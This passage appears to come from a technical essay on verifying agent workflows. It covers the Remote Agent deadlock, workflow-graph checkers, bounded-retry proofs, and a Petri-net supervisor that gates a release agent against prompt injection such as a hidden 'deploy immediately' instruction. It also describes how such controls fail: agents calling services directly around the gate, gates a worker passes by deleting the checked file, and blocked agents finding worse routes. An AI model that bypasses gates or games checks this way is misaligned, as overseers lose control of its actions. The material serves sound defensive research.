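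When Remote Agent started the engine, it also issued a backup command to turn the engine off. Rayman reports that this command shut the engine down. Like the payment agent's timer, the command did not depend on the blocked process recovering.

However, the human fallback was slow. JPL puts the first part of the experiment at 29 hours, so it ended at about 4 p.m. on Tuesday, nine hours after the ground team noticed the problem. The team could take that long because the spacecraft was cruising safely. Some manoeuvres, such as the Cassini probe's entry into orbit around Saturn, leave no time for people to step in. Bernard and colleagues give Cassini's orbit entry as an example of a sequence that engineers design to continue despite faults.

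### The same gap in newer code

Simplified, the thread that got stuck in flight ran this loop:

```
repeat:
    if count = event1.count:
        wait for event1
    count = event1.count
    signal event2
```

The other thread had to receive event 2 before it could signal event 1. If event 1 arrived after the first thread's test but before its wait, the first thread missed it and never signalled event 2, so both threads waited forever. The daemon had the same gap between test and wait, but another change on the spacecraft could still wake it. The first thread could be woken only by the other thread, which was waiting for event 2.

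The 1997 model could not have included this loop, because programmers wrote it after that analysis ended. Havelund and colleagues add that their purpose in 1997 was to evaluate the method. They had not been assigned to verify the whole executive and lacked the resources to do so.

Garret gives another reason. He says the executive's language was designed to rule out deadlocks, and that a formal proof confirmed this for programs that used only the language's constructs. One programmer couldn't get the behaviour he needed that way, so he called a lower-level Lisp function. Garret blames himself for not making the rule against this clear. The published code fits this account, since it reads the event counter with a notation that Lisp programmers normally use to reach a package's internals. But Havelund and colleagues describe no such general proof, and their analysis had found race conditions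 in the executive's core services.

### Finding the error in a weekend

On Friday, 21 May, the Remote Agent team gave the verification group at Ames the executive's source code and challenged them to find the error. The group split into two teams. The first team read the code and by Saturday afternoon had picked out roughly 700 suspicious lines. They gave these lines to the second team without saying what was suspicious about them, and by Sunday morning the second team had built a model that reached the same deadlock as the spacecraft.

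They wrote the model in Java and used their own tool, Java PathFinder, to translate it for SPIN. They had built the tool to avoid translating programs by hand, but it couldn't read Lisp, so they still had to write the Java version themselves.

They also had to simplify the event counter, because a counter that grows without limit creates infinitely many states. In the model, it counted from 0 to 2 and then returned to 0. This could have led the checker to a wrong result, because after exactly three events the counter has the same value as if no events had happened.

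The group later applied a tool that avoids this problem by replacing the counters with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the thread's count equals the event's count. If the two are equal and another event arrives, they become unequal. If the tool cannot determine whether they are equal after an event, the model checker tries both possibilities. The resulting model includes every run of the real program but can add impossible ones, so it may cause false alarms but doesn't hide errors.

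### How much the case proves

Verification had found the same error pattern two years before the flight, but not in the code that failed. In the slides *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, Pecheur, a member of the Ames group, counts this as having already found the flight error.

The 1997 analysis is strong evidence that model checking can find errors that testing misses. The team did not know in advance what they would find, and one of the error patterns they found later caused a failure in space after thousands of ground runs had missed it. A model checker tries every order of thread switches that the model allows, which testers cannot do because they cannot control exactly when the scheduler switches threads.

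The weekend exercise is weaker evidence. The group already knew that the error involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. SPIN confirmed their suspicion, which was useful, but this doesn't show that the group would have found the error by checking the whole executive before launch. They would have had to model far more code, and the 3,000 lines in 1997 had already taken 12 person-weeks.

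Nobody had model checked the code that caused the deadlock, so the deadlock is not evidence against model checking. It does show that a result for one part of a program is weak evidence about the rest, even when the same mistake appears in both. In this case, a simpler method might have been enough. After 1997, the developers knew that a test followed by a wait was dangerous outside a critical section. The first weekend team found such a place within a day by reading the code, and someone looking for the same pattern before launch could have found it without building a model.

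## Checking an agent's workflow graph before it runs

The NASA team had to build a model of Remote Agent's code by hand before a checker could analyze it. For many language-model agents, a program can build such a model almost instantly because developers already write the agent's control flow as a graph. Each node of this workflow graph is a step, such as a call to a language model, a tool, a router that picks the next step, or a pause for human approval. The edges show which step may follow which. A language model often chooses which edge to follow, but it can choose only from the edges in the graph.

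Some agents have no workflow graph to check. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* found that 42 of 70 open-source agent projects ran an unstructured loop instead.

### Extracting the graph

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a tool that reads workflow graphs from four frameworks, each of which describes a workflow differently:

- In LangGraph, the developer adds nodes and edges one by one.
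- In CrewAI, the developer lists tasks, and a setting determines whether they run in sequence or under a manager.
- In AutoGen, agents take turns in a group conversation.
- In Google's Agent Development Kit, the developer nests agents inside sequences, parallel groups and loops.

Agentproof converts workflows from all four frameworks into one kind of graph with labelled nodes and edges, and adds a start and an exit where the framework has none. Writing the same model by hand for SPIN takes about 60 lines for an email workflow with eight nodes.

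If the extractor misses an edge, every later result applies to the wrong graph. It found all the nodes and edges in 27 test cases, but the cases used simplified stand-ins for the frameworks' objects rather than real projects. It also made mistakes about which nodes were human. In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies an approval step by the word "human" in its name, so it misclassifies a step called `manager_approval` as a model call and raises a false alarm. The same rule could cause a worse error by counting a step called `humanize_reply`, which only makes the text sound less robotic, as human approval. The next version is due to use LangGraph's own markers for interrupting a run, which are more reliable.

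### Deleting the human nodes

Take an agent that answers a company's email:

| Step | Kind | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| start | entry | classify |
| classify | model call | draft |
| draft | tool | route |
| route | router | review, or send if the email is urgent |
| review | human | send if approved, draft if rejected |
| send | tool | done |
| done | exit | none |

Suppose the company wants a person to see every email before it goes out. Agentproof's basic check only asks whether the graph contains a human node at all. This graph passes, although urgent emails skip the review. An optional stricter check, which the paper calls human-gate coverage, finds the gap:

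1. Mark the sensitive tools, here "send".
2. Delete every human node, along with the edges into and out of it.
3. Search the remaining graph from the start.
4. Report any sensitive tool that the search still reaches.

The search still reaches "send" with "review" deleted, so Agentproof reports the path start → classify → draft → route → send. If the developer redirects urgent emails to "review" as well, the search ends at "route" and the check passes.

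Deleting the human nodes leaves every path that avoids them intact, so the search would find any such path to "send". If the search doesn't reach "send", every path to it goes through a human node, including the infinitely many paths that repeat the loop between "draft" and "review". The search visits each node and edge at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

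The check does not depend on what the human decides, so it would pass a workflow that sends the email after a rejection. It would also pass one that reuses a single approval for a hundred emails.

### Following a policy along every path

Other policies depend on the order of events. For these, Agentproof translates the policy into a finite automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur. The policy `draft -> F review` should ensure that a review follows each draft. Its automaton has three states:

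- **Idle:** no draft needs a review. A draft moves the automaton to "waiting".
- **Waiting:** a draft needs a review. A review moves the automaton back to "idle", and another draft moves it to "violated".
- **Violated:** the agent has broken the policy, and the automaton stays here.

Agentproof then searches the product of the graph and the automaton, which consists of pairs of a step in the graph and the automaton's state on arrival there. The original email graph has seven steps and the automaton has three states, so there are at most 21 pairs. The search starts at (start, idle) and reaches nine of them. After "draft" it arrives at (route, waiting). From there it can go to (review, waiting), where the review returns the automaton to "idle", or straight to (send, waiting) and then (done, waiting).

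The last of these pairs represents an urgent email that went out without a review. By the published rules, Agentproof reports no violation, because the automaton is only "waiting". "A review eventually follows" is a liveness property, so the tool checks only the safety property that no second draft comes before a review. This makes sense while an agent is running, because the review may still come. But a graph shows where runs end, so the tool could reject any path that reaches an exit while the automaton is waiting.

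A step limit catches the error. Under `draft -> F[<=2] review`, the review must come within two steps of the draft. On the urgent path, the two steps after the draft are "route" and "send", so the automaton reaches "violated" and Agentproof reports the path. But the limit can also reject a correct path when the workflow changes. For example, if the developer adds a spelling check between "route" and "review", the review comes one step too late.

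Some of the example policies have a more basic problem. The one meant to ensure that software releases are approved, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires the approval after the release. An agent that releases the software once and never gets approval also passes. The published grammar cannot express the natural rule, "no release until someone approves", because its "until" form cannot negate an event. Xavier and colleagues cite as a strength of the language that all 15 of their policies fit the grammar, but they acknowledge that the language's designers also wrote the policies.

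### Eighteen workflows

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written, each with 5 to 12 nodes. Five workflows (27 per cent, as the paper rounds it) had structural defects. Two had dead ends, where the agent would silently stop, and one could not reach its exit. Another had a wrongly labelled router, and the fifth had a tool node that declared no tools. Ten workflows (55 per cent) broke the policy that each must have a human node.

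These figures don't show how common such defects are in production, and the paper doesn't claim that they do. The researchers planted typical defects, so the 27 per cent mostly shows that the tool detects the kinds of defect it was built to detect. The 55 per cent also depends on which workflows need a human. For this check, the paper reports one false positive and a precision of 0.75, leaving out cases it labels arguable, which works out at three clear violations and six arguable cases. The other eight workflows have a human node somewhere, but the basic check doesn't show that the node guards anything.

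The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, which is fast enough for a developer to run them after every code change.

Agentproof also treats every edge out of a router as possible, even if the router's conditions rule it out. This doesn't hide violations but can cause false alarms, and nobody has measured how many. If a program adds agents or edges during a run, as some frameworks allow, the earlier result no longer applies. *Auditable Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that scans of this kind can flag a missing approval step before deployment but cannot guarantee what happens at runtime.

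### An exit that the agent can always reach

Agentproof searches forward from the start to confirm that every exit is reachable, and backward from the exits to confirm that every step the agent can reach has a path to an exit. In the email graph, the backward search from "done" finds all the other steps, so the graph passes.

This proves that the agent can finish from any state it reaches (`AG EF done` in the notation used earlier), but not that it will finish (`AG AF done`). If the reviewer rejects every draft, the agent repeats "draft", "route" and "review" forever, even though an exit is only two steps from "review". Agentproof's formal definitions don't cover this run because they define a trace as a finite sequence.

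The backward search detects loops that have no exit. It flagged one of the 18 workflows, a brainstorming session in which agents took turns indefinitely. If the developer added an exit that a language model could select, the workflow would pass the check, but it could still run indefinitely if the model never selected that exit.

Strong fairness would again turn "can" into "will", but here it amounts to assuming that the reviewer eventually approves some draft.

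### Budgets that force a stop

A budget removes the need for this assumption. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) builds workflows from units that each have a worker, a gate and a budget. The worker, usually a language-model agent, attempts a task, and the gate, a separate program that the worker cannot modify, checks the result. The budget limits the number of attempts to m, so the loop has to stop, as the payment agent's retries did once they had a counter.

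The proof is harder when a later step can send work back to an earlier one. Suppose the email agent drafts a reply and then translates it, with three attempts at each step. If the translation keeps failing because the draft is ambiguous, a repair sends the agent back to the draft. Both steps then need fresh attempts, so the repair resets their counters, and the proof can no longer rely on those counters running out.

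Bhardwaj and colleagues solve this with a second counter that no repair can refill. It limits the number of repairs in the whole run to R. The proof follows a pair of numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left. With R = 1, a run might go like this:

| Event | Repairs left | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|
| The run begins | 1 | 6 |
| The draft passes on the second attempt | 1 | 4 |
| The translation fails three times | 1 | 1 |
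| The agent repairs the draft | 0 | 6 |

Pairs are compared by repairs first and by attempts only if the repairs are equal. In this order, every attempt and every repair makes the pair smaller, which cannot go on forever. The total number of attempts is at most

(R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

for a workflow with n steps, here 2 × (3 + 3) = 12. An operator can work this out from the configuration file before the run starts. The scheduler in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* has a similar bound without the factor R + 1, because it never reruns a finished step.

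The paper requires a single repair counter for the whole graph, on the grounds that with separate counters two steps could keep repairing each other. Separate counters would also prevent this if no repair ever refilled them, because their sum could only fall. A single counter makes that condition easier to enforce.

A crash could also reset the repair counter, as with the payment agent's retries, so the software counts repairs from a permanent log instead of keeping the number in memory. When the researchers removed this feature, their test ran endlessly instead of failing.

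The proof assumes nothing about how good the worker is, but it does need these conditions:

- **Every call to a worker ends.** The software can cut off a worker that exceeds its time limit.
- **Every check by a gate ends.** The software never interrupts a gate, because half a check gives no verdict. A gate that hangs therefore breaks the guarantee.
- **No step is waiting for a human.** If an approval is outstanding, the workflow pauses for as long as the person takes.

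Because of the last condition, the theorem does not cover an agent that has asked a person for a decision and got no answer, which is the case that matters most for escalation. Such an agent would need something like the payment agent's timer, which withdraws permission when no acknowledgement arrives.

### Stopping without finishing

A run in this system can end as "done", halted, killed or in error, and the termination theorem does not distinguish between these outcomes. While Bhardwaj and colleagues were preparing the paper, one of their loops used up all its attempts on every run and then halted, as proved. The agent program was returning empty output, but no log entry recorded this. When a hard limit stops a run, the software keeps some time in reserve to write a handover note, but writing a note does not by itself count as escalation.

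A second theorem guarantees that the software reports "done" only if the log contains a passing verdict from every step's gate, regardless of whether the worker claims to have finished. This guarantee depends on how well the gates check the work. In their catalogue of workflows, the researchers found 47 gates that a worker could satisfy by leaving out the thing to be checked, for example by deleting the file. All 47 had passed code review. After repairing them, the team tested the gates on 209 deliberately damaged results, and the gates accepted none. When the team tried a new kind of damage, the gates wrongly accepted 23.3 per cent of the results.

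Researchers who study business processes have a stricter idea of finishing. A workflow net is a Petri net with one start place and one end place, and a token in the start place represents a new case, such as an insurance claim. *Deciding Reachability and the Covering Problem with Diagnostics* (2026) gives the standard definition of a sound workflow net:

- **Option to complete:** from every reachable marking, the net can reach the marking with one token in the end place and none elsewhere.
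- **Proper completion:** once a token is in the end place, no tokens remain anywhere else.
- **No dead transitions:** every transition can fire in some run.

"Sound" here describes the workflow, not a proof. *Markings in Perpetual Free-Choice Nets Are Fully Characterized by Their Enabled Transitions* (2018) gives an equivalent test, which adds a transition that moves the token from the end back to the start. The original net is sound exactly when the new net is live in Murata's sense and has a limit on the number of tokens in each place.

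Proper completion rules out an error that an exit check misses. Suppose the email agent splits its work after "review", sending the reply on one branch and alerting a supervisor on the other. If the workflow ends as soon as the reply is sent, it may report success while the alert is still waiting. A check for proper completion detects this error because a token is left on the second branch.

Soundness is still only a "can" property, so it neither implies termination nor follows from it. Three versions of the email agent show the difference:

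| After a rejected draft, the agent | Can it always still complete? | Does it always stop? |
|---|---|---|
| writes another, without limit | Yes | No |
| writes up to three, then halts | No, not after the third rejection | Yes |
| writes up to three, then asks a person to write the reply | Yes | Only if the person answers |

The budget in the second version guarantees a stop but removes the option to complete. The third version restores that option, but its guarantee depends on a human, a case the termination theorem does not cover.

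Checking soundness also becomes harder when workflows can cancel or restart work. Blondin, Finkel and colleagues (2024), in *Soundness of reset workflow nets*, study nets in which a transition can empty whole places at once, as when a customer cancels an order. No algorithm can decide soundness for every such net. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare their repairs to these resets and give this limit as a reason for proving the weaker property, that the workflow stops within a known number of attempts. But if all of a workflow's budgets are fixed, its scheduler has finitely many states, and a model checker could in principle examine them all.

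Research on workflow nets also provides some evidence about real designs, which Agentproof's benchmark cannot. Blondin and colleagues cite a survey reporting that more than 20 per cent of the processes in a reference collection from the software company SAP had flaws such as deadlocks. These are business processes rather than AI agent workflows, but the diagrams are similar.

### Rules for escalation and appeal

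A graph can contain an escalation step that nobody can use. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) describes an example based on Wikipedia. An agent bans a user for repeatedly undoing other people's edits. The user may appeal by writing on a page, but the ban stops them from writing on any page. A search through the graph would still find a path to the appeal, because every step is in place and connected.

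To detect this, the model must represent more than the order of steps. Flandre and colleagues build workflows from reusable blocks such as "assess", "plan" and "enforce". Each block declares which messages it accepts, which facts it changes and which conditions must hold before it runs. Here the "enforce" block sets the user's status to "banned", and the block for writing on a page can run only if the status is not "banned".

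Their tool checks twelve rules. Most concern evidence and authority, for instance that a ban must pass through a single point of decision. Two concern the way to a human or a review:

- **Rule 11:** an appeal must remain reachable from outside even after enforcement has restricted the user.
- **Rule 12:** a step that detects the need for escalation must lead to a step that reviews or mediates.

When a workflow breaks a rule, the tool highlights the affected part and suggests a repair. Rule 12 only requires an escalation route to exist. It doesn't cover delivery or acknowledgement, so a workflow that escalates to a review queue nobody reads would still satisfy it.

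The researchers tested the tool on 48 workflows, half of them correct and half with one to three planted errors, and then on 168 variants with the same logic but a different layout. It found every planted error and raised no false alarms on the 48. Because the same team wrote the rules and planted the violations, they present the result as a test of the software, not of how many real design errors the rules cover. The variants show that the tool still finds an error when a task is split between two agents.

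Design errors seem to be common. Flandre and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,642 recorded agent runs, in which 44.2 per cent of the problems came from poor system design. That category includes ambiguous prompts, which no check on a graph would find.

### Thirty properties to check

The tools described so far check fixed patterns. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, offer a wider catalogue of 30 properties in temporal logic. Sixteen concern a host agent, which receives a request, divides it into sub-tasks and passes these to other agents or tools. The other 14 concern the life of a single sub-task, from creation through dispatch, retries and fallbacks to its end. Two examples are liveness properties:

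- `AG (request → AF response)`: every request from a user eventually gets a response.
- `AG (created → AF (completed ∨ error ∨ cancelled))`: every sub-task eventually ends in one of three ways.

Both are "will" properties, so they are stronger than Agentproof's exit check. They also need assumptions that are not in the formulas. The second fails if a sub-task can fail and retry forever, so it depends on a limit like the one in *Bounded Loops*. The first fails if the host agent waits for another agent that never answers. The catalogue covers this with another property, that every call to another agent eventually gets a response. As with the payment agent's alerts, a network that loses messages can break this guarantee unless a local timeout counts as a response. Allegrini and colleagues mention timeouts in their explanation, but the formula only includes "response".

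One of the weaker properties is meant to say that it is "always possible" for the host agent to reply, but its formula, `EF response`, only requires that one run from the start lead to a reply. An agent that could get stuck forever after its first step would still satisfy it if a different first step led to a reply. The formula that matches the description is `AG EF response`.

None of the 30 properties requires a failed sub-task to be escalated to a person. "Error" is a permanent end state. The nearest guarantee is that the user eventually gets some response, which need not mention the failure. An operator who needs escalation would have to add a property such as `AG (error → AF alert sent)`.

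Allegrini and colleagues specify these properties but don't check them on a working system, and they leave deriving models automatically from code to future work. Agentproof's extractors derive part of such a model, but their graphs record only which steps can follow one another. To check the catalogue of properties, a tool would also need to extract the retry limits, timeouts and failure states.

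## A Petri-net supervisor for a software-release agent

Agentproof and similar tools check a workflow before it runs and leave the developer to fix any problems. Supervisory control, a branch of control theory, also computes the fix. An algorithm takes a model of everything a system could do and a list of forbidden states, then works out which steps a supervisor must refuse while the system runs. Gu and Zhu (2026) apply this method to language-model agents in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*.

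The main example is an agent that releases software. It plans a patch (a change to the code), runs tests and a security scan, requests a human review, and rolls out the approved patch. An attacker might attempt prompt injection by hiding the instruction "deploy immediately" in a bug report that the agent reads. A rule in the agent's prompt is a weak defence, because the rule and the attacker's instruction are both text that the language model may or may not follow.

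### Four checks on every proposal

Gu and Zhu treat the language model as untrusted. It can only propose actions, and a separate, trusted program acts as a gate. The gate executes a proposed action only if it passes four checks:

1. **Interface:** the proposal corresponds to one of this agent's transitions in a Petri net.
2. **Validator:** the details of the action are acceptable. For example, the recipient of a message is on an approved list.
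3. **Net:** the transition's input places hold the tokens it needs.
4. **Supervisor:** the supervisor permits the transition in the current marking.

If a check fails, the agent receives an error and may propose another action. The third check depends only on the Petri net's tokens, not on how the agent words its proposal, so a premature "deploy" fails whether the agent made a mistake or followed an injected instruction.

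The net and the supervisor control which actions happen, in what order and how often, but they don't check the content of those actions. If a reviewer approves a patch with a hidden backdoor, the gate lets it through. A permitted message can also carry a stolen password unless the validator catches it, and Gu and Zhu do not analyse the validator.

### Events that a supervisor cannot refuse

Control theorists developed the method in the 1980s for systems such as factories and communication networks. Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down or a channel losing a message.

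They illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is for one animal only, and the supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The algorithm finds the solution that gives the animals the most freedom. In that solution, as soon as one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor locks the other in.

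The release agent's own actions, such as starting a rollout, are the controllable transitions. Test results, human decisions and incidents are uncontrollable, so the gate can only record them by updating the marking. A supervisor must therefore block even a step that is harmless in itself if uncontrollable events could then lead to a forbidden marking.

### Approvals that can be spent only once

A program that stores an approval as a flag can read the flag any number of times, so an attacker could reuse one approval for a second release. Gu and Zhu store each approval as a token in a place called "approved". (They call tokens "marks" to avoid confusion with a language model's tokens.) Each human approval adds one token and each execution removes one, and no other transition changes the place. So at any time

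tokens in "approved" = initial tokens + approvals − executions

A place cannot hold fewer than zero tokens, which gives

executions ≤ approvals + initial tokens

If the place starts empty, executions never exceed approvals. As with the token count for the level crossing, proving this doesn't require searching through the markings, and the proof holds for any number of approvals. Gu and Zhu use the term "monitor place" for a place that enforces such a limit. A monitor place can also enforce a spending limit if it starts with one token for each permitted call.

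The guarantee fails if the transition returns the approval token after using it. The net then checks only that an approval exists, so one approval permits any number of executions.

A token can also carry a digest, a short code computed from the patch. The gate accepts the token only for a patch with the same digest, so nobody can swap the patch after the review. The inequality then holds for each patch separately.

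Counting approvals doesn't show that anyone reviewed the patch carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most such prompts with an automatic check, but the gap between approval and careful review is large.

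A monitor place is also not enough when a budget can run out halfway through a task, or when an outside event can invalidate a condition that held earlier. For example, an incident may freeze all releases just after a reviewer has approved one. The supervisor has to look ahead to handle these cases.

### Computing which steps to refuse

The modeller first lists the forbidden markings and the terminal ones, at which a run is over. Terminal markings include completion of the task, abstention (the agent stops without acting) and escalation. The algorithm starts with all reachable markings and then:

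1. removes the forbidden markings;
2. removes every marking from which an uncontrollable transition leads to a removed one, and repeats this until it finds no more;
3. removes every marking that has no path to a terminal marking through the markings that are left;
4. returns to step 2, and stops when neither step 2 nor step 3 removes anything.

The return to step 2 is necessary because step 3 may have removed a marking that an outside event can still bring about.

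The supervisor then refuses every controllable transition that leads to a removed marking. If the algorithm removed the initial marking, no supervisor can both keep the system safe and ensure that it can always finish. Otherwise, this supervisor is maximally permissive, meaning any other supervisor with these two properties refuses at least the same transitions in every marking it reaches.

The computation happens before the agent starts, and at runtime the gate only looks up the answer in a table. The release net has at most 32 markings, but state explosion still limits the method for larger nets.

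### A rollout that goes live by itself

The release net forbids only one thing, which is a release going live during a freeze. An incident starts a freeze and a "thaw" ends it. A run ends when the release is live, when the tests or the review fail, or when the agent aborts a rollout that a freeze has caught. Gu and Zhu compute the supervisor for five versions of the net:

| Version | Reachable markings | Left after steps 1 and 2 | Left at the end | Can a release go live? |
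|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor can stop a rollout from completing; freezes never end | 27 | 26 | 22 | No |
| The same, but the agent can abort a rollout | 28 | 27 | 25 | No |
| The same, and freezes can end | 30 | 28 | 28 | Yes |
| The same, but a rollout completes by itself | 30 | 26 | 24 | No |
| The same, with a separate publish step | 32 | 30 | 30 | Yes |

In the first two versions, a freeze can leave an approved patch waiting forever, so the supervisor prevents the approval. The third version works only because it lets the supervisor hold back a rollout that is already under way. In reality, the deployment infrastructure completes the rollout without any input from the agent.

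The fourth version models this, and the algorithm removes six markings:

- Step 1 removes the two forbidden markings. In both, a release went live during a freeze, and the freeze has since ended in one of them.
- Step 2 removes the marking in which a rollout is under way during a freeze, because the rollout could complete. It then removes the one in which a rollout is under way without a freeze, because an incident could start one.
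- Step 3 removes the two markings with an unused approval. The supervisor now has to refuse every rollout, so such an approval leads nowhere.

No safe supervisor can therefore allow any deployment in this version. The agent can't stop a rollout once it has started, so a supervisor that let one start would be safe only if no incident happened before the rollout completed.

Keeping 24 markings is too optimistic, because the supervisor avoids unused approvals by preventing the reviewer from approving. In reality, the supervisor can't control test results or reviews, and a model that reflects this must remove more markings. The marking with a pending review is removed because the review could end in an unused approval. The markings from which the agent can only request a review are removed next, and so on back to the start. Only the six terminal markings remain, so no safe supervisor can ensure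 that the agent is always able to finish.

The release net has no step that lets the agent hand an approved patch to a human. Adding one would remove this dead end, because escalation counts as terminal, but it would still not make deployment safe.

The fifth version repairs the deployment process by ending each rollout in a "staged" state. The release goes live only when the agent takes a separate publish step. The supervisor can refuse this step during a freeze and never has to refuse any other step the net allows. The algorithm removes only the two forbidden markings, even when test results and reviews are uncontrollable.

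This is the most useful result in the paper. A stricter gate could not have fixed the fourth version, and the order in which the algorithm removed markings pointed to the cause.

### "Can finish" and "finishes with probability one"

Ramadge and Wonham call a system nonblocking if every run can be extended to a completed task. Gu and Zhu likewise require that a terminal marking be reachable from every marking the supervised system can reach. In the notation used earlier, this is `AG EF terminal`, a "can" property. If a freeze begins while a release is staged, the release can still go live after a thaw. But the net doesn't force the thaw to happen or the agent to propose publishing afterwards.

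In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) extends Schneider's result on monitors to agents that use tools and proves that a gate placed before irreversible actions can enforce only safety properties. Because the gate can only refuse actions, it cannot enforce a rule such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". It cannot take back a payment that has gone out, and blocking the payment would also stop an agent that was going to confirm it. Ray does not prove a separate theorem for escalation to a human.

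Gu and Zhu strengthen "can finish" to "finishes with probability one" by adding assumptions about chance:

- The agent's choice depends only on the current marking. After a refusal it draws again from the same probabilities.
- Every action that the maximally permissive supervisor allows has some chance of being the agent's next proposal.
- Whenever outside events are possible, each of them has some chance of happening next.
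- Outside events never crowd out the agent completely while it has a permitted action.

Because there are finitely many markings, these assumptions imply that there is a number of rounds n and a probability p above zero such that, from any marking, a run ends within n rounds with probability at least p. The chance that the run is still going after k × n rounds is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows, although this argument does not guarantee that it ends by any particular round. If p is 1 per cent, for instance, the chance is below 1 in 20,000 at k = 1,000.

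The assumptions serve the same purpose as strong fairness did for the payment agent, and they are doubtful for the same reason. Gu and Zhu acknowledge this, and their safety result doesn't depend on them.

### Fewer restrictions, more retries

Each refusal requires another call to the language model, but the maximally permissive supervisor does not always need the fewest calls. Gu and Zhu show this with a small counterexample in which an agent can go directly to its goal or enter a room first. From the room, it can leave for the goal or cause a fault. The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent enter because it can still refuse the fault, while a stricter supervisor refuses entry.

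Let a be the probability that the agent proposes to enter the room, and b the probability that it proposes the fault once inside. Suppose a = 0.5, and b = 0.99 because an injected instruction in the room keeps demanding the fault:

| | Maximally permissive | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calls to the model | 1 + a/(1 − b) = 51 | 1/(1 − a) = 2 |
| Expected refusals | ab/(1 − b) = 49.5 | a/(1 − a) = 1 |
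| Chance of failing with a limit of 10 calls | ab⁹ = 46% | a¹⁰ = 0.1% |

Both supervisors are safe. The permissive one refuses fewer proposals in any given marking, but it lets the agent reach a state where almost every proposal fails. As b approaches 1, its cost grows without limit.

Gu and Zhu prove that the safe supervisor needing the fewest calls on average refuses an otherwise permitted step only if admitting it would lead to more calls in the long run than refusing it and letting the agent try again. Applying this rule requires an estimate of the agent's probabilities. A wrong estimate cannot make the system unsafe, but it can add many calls. If a is really 0.99 and b is 0.01, the stricter supervisor needs 100 calls on average and the permissive one only 2.

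The release agent may run its tests and its security scan in either order. Suppose an injected instruction makes it propose an immediate rollout with probability h whenever it has run the tests but not the scan. If h is above 43/60 (about 72 per cent), requiring the scan first leads to fewer refusals, and one extra monitor place enforces this order. At h = 0.98, premature proposals add about 24 refusals per run under the maximally permissive supervisor, which allows either order, while requiring the scan first adds about 1.2.

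Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate in commercial use, in which a language model evaluates each risky action. A refusal comes with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so the agent doesn't simply draw another action. Gu and Zhu's cost calculation instead assumes that the agent can't see which actions the gate would permit. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, Anthropic's gate stops the agent and escalates to a human, or ends the process if no human is present.

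A limit like this replaces further retries with escalation. A limit of three refusals in a row would stop the agent in the room example in 49 per cent of runs under the permissive supervisor and in 12.5 per cent under the stricter one.

An agent that looks for another way when a gate blocks it may also find a worse one. Ray ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. Twenty-nine attacks succeeded only without the lighter of two gates, but 22 succeeded only with it. Some of these differences may be chance, but they suggest that replaying recorded runs is a poor way to test a gate. The heavier gate did better, since 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. In a larger test, the heavier gate cut the attack success rate from 4.7 to 0.4 per cent, but it blocked 78 per cent of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 per cent.

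### A prompt-injection test without a language model

Gu and Zhu tested their gate with a script in place of the agent. The script proposes the correct next step, except that an injected instruction sometimes makes it propose an immediate rollout. The researchers varied the probability of this from 0 to 50 per cent. With a probability of 15 per cent, the script also proposes a legitimate step two places too early. They ran 10,000 episodes at each setting and compared three designs:

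- **No gate:** every proposal goes to its tool.
- **Classifier:** a simulated filter misses 10 or 30 per cent of injected proposals and never blocks legitimate ones.
- **Petri-net gate:** the four checks apply.

The Petri-net gate allowed no unauthorised deployments, and the script completed every task, although the gate refused about 1.5 legitimate but early steps per episode. The other designs allowed unauthorised deployments in about 15 per cent of episodes even without injections, because the script sometimes proposed the rollout before the approval. More injections raised this figure, though less with the classifier than with no gate.

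The result of zero was certain in advance, because a rollout needs a token that only an approval can produce. The test therefore shows that the software follows the rule, but gives little evidence of how the gate would perform with a real agent. The comparison also puts the classifier at a disadvantage, because the setup prevents it from stopping an early rollout. The assumed miss rates are plausible, though, since Anthropic reports that its classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

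The test also left out the most interesting part of the design, the supervisor's ability to refuse publication during a freeze. Every review succeeded and no incident occurred, so the tokens alone produced the result.

### Four assumptions about the running system

The safety proof is about the net. Gu and Zhu prove that it carries over to the running system under four assumptions, and they show with examples that none of them can be dropped. The fourth has two parts:

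| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| **Correct start:** the initial marking describes the real system | The net starts with an approval that no human gave |
| **Matching steps:** each action or event changes the system in the way its transition changes the marking | The interface treats a call that deletes the production database as one that deletes the test copy |
| **Complete list of hazards:** every marking that isn't forbidden describes only safe states | The list of forbidden markings omits a leaked password |
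| **Complete mediation of actions:** every consequential action passes through the gate | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line |
| **Complete mediation of events:** the gate verifies and records every outside event | An incident freezes releases, but the gate never learns of it and admits a release |

The proof is by induction on the steps of the run. The net matches the system at the start, and each step preserves the match, so at every point some permitted marking describes the system. By the third assumption, the system is therefore safe throughout the run.

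Different people have to make these assumptions true. The modeller is responsible for the initial marking and the list of hazards. Operators can ensure that all the agent's actions go through the gate by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and giving the credentials for its tools only to the gate. Remote Agent, similarly, could reach the spacecraft only through the RAX manager. Gu and Zhu consider the interface, which translates proposals into transitions, the part most prone to error, and one wrong entry there is enough to defeat a correct net.

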